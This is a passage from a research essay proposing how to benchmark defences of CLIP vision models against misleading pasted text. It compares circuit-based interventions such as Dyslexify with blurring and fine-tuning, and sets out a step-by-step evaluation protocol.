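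A vision benchmark would need to compare circuits and measure how useful they are for correcting the same models. MIB does only the first, and *AxBench* measures control without comparing circuits. Scoring would be easier than in *AxBench* in one respect, because with labelled images there is no need for a second model to judge the results. The benchmark should include failures other than those caused by misleading text, such as reliance on the background cues in Waterbirds, and simple baselines such as blurring or a changed prompt.

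The ranking of methods could depend on which side effects a benchmark counts. With ViT-B, Dyslexify recovered 73% of the accuracy lost to pasted text and kept all of the accuracy on clean images. Blurring recovered 79% and kept practically all of the clean accuracy. The harmonic mean of these two measures is 0.84 for Dyslexify and 0.88 for blurring. Dyslexify also kept 45% of the model's ability to pick the right word from a short list, and including this as a third measure lowers its score to 0.65. Hufe and colleagues did not test reading after blurring, but a blur that hides the text should leave the model with very little ability to read it, which would bring blurring's score close to zero. Whether this makes blurring worse depends on whether the user needs the model to read, so a benchmark should publish the separate measures as well as the total.

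### Comparing methods on equal terms

Every method should get the same images for searching, training and tuning. Hufe and colleagues gave Dyslexify and Defense-Prefix the same training images, though the prefix may still have been poorly tuned for larger models. Varying the amount of data would also help, because a circuit might be the best choice with 50 labelled images and fine-tuning the best with 5,000.

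Which of two methods looks better can depend on the strength at which they are tested. Suppose method A gains 12 points of accuracy under attack when clean accuracy falls by 1 point, and 13 when it falls by 3, while method B gains 8 and 20 points for the same losses. A is better if the user can accept only the smaller loss, and B is better otherwise. Comparisons should therefore show results over the full range of strengths. Żukowska and colleagues plotted results over a range of strengths, and Hufe and colleagues plotted accuracy as they switched off more heads, but the two groups used different models and images. Żukowska and colleagues also don't describe using separate images to choose the strength they report, so the test images may have influenced that choice.

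Random controls need enough draws to be informative. Liu and colleagues compared their heads with 20 random sets in each model. If the selected heads were no better than a random set, they would still have a 1 in 21 chance of beating all 20. Beating all 20 in five models is good evidence, but a study of one model should use at least 100 sets. The random sets should also come from the same layers as the circuit and change the activations by a similar amount. Otherwise, the circuit could outperform them just because the intervention on it is stronger.

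Predictions made in advance are the best way to test whether a circuit explains anything. Dhawan wrote down expected results before running the analyses and reported the failures. One prediction was that at least 35 of the 50 fly models would detect motion in a certain still pattern, as real flies do. Only three did so for one version of the pattern, and a different three for the other. Without the written prediction, this result would have been easy to leave out or reinterpret.

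The most useful predictions for a vision circuit concern side effects. Before suppressing a circuit for the word "orange", researchers could predict how much worse the model will become at recognising real oranges, lemons and basketballs. They could then compare these predictions with simpler ones, such as that classes with similar text embeddings will lose the most accuracy. People who favour circuits say that a map of the computation is for predicting side effects, and a circuit that does this could be valuable even if another method gave better protection.

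### A protocol

The following experiment would cover most of these gaps for misleading text. It needs no new technology, and most of the computing time would go into circuit searches and fine-tuning.

1. Choose at least three CLIP models of different sizes, including ViT-L, where the trained prefix has done unusually well. Divide the images into sets for search, tuning and final testing, with different attack words, lettering and layouts in each set.
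2. Compare switching off heads, steering along edges, removing a direction at the best single layer, suppressing SAE features, fine-tuning with averaged weights, and blurring. Give each method the same images and the same number of tuning trials. Include 100 random sets of heads and 100 of edges.
3. Before the final test, write down which classes each intervention should harm and by how much.
4. Run every method at ten or more strengths. Compare protection at the same loss of clean accuracy, for instance one point, and measure word reading and the recognition of real objects named by the attack words.
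5. Repeat each search on ten samples of images. Report how much the protection varies, as well as how much the circuits overlap.
6. Let an attacker who knows the defence make a fixed number of attempts on each image.
7. Fine-tune each model on an unrelated task and test the old interventions again without a new search.

The final test needs several thousand images. If 10% of the images are classified correctly under only one of the two methods being compared, estimating the difference in accuracy to within 1 percentage point takes about 3,800 images at 95% confidence.

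The result would favour circuits if intervening on them gave clearly more protection than removing a direction at the best single layer, with the same loss of clean accuracy and on words not used in the search. A lead of at least 3 points in most of the models would be convincing if it held across repeated searches and against the adaptive attacker. It would also favour circuits if they predicted side effects better than text similarity did. Combining these tests with the experiment that crosses directions with locations would show whether the advantage came from the choice of location.

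The results would count against circuits if the single-layer direction or fine-tuning did as well as the circuit with the same data, or if the best of the random sets, chosen on the tuning images, came close to the circuit on the test images. A defence that worked only for the words in its search set would not be a general defence, however faithful its circuit was. If the old circuit stopped working after routine fine-tuning, while a new direction could be computed in minutes, circuits would be hard to justify for models that change often.

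The outcome could also be mixed. A circuit might give no more protection than a direction but correctly predict that suppressing "orange" harms the recognition of oranges. It would then make sense to apply the direction and use the circuit to decide what to check before release.
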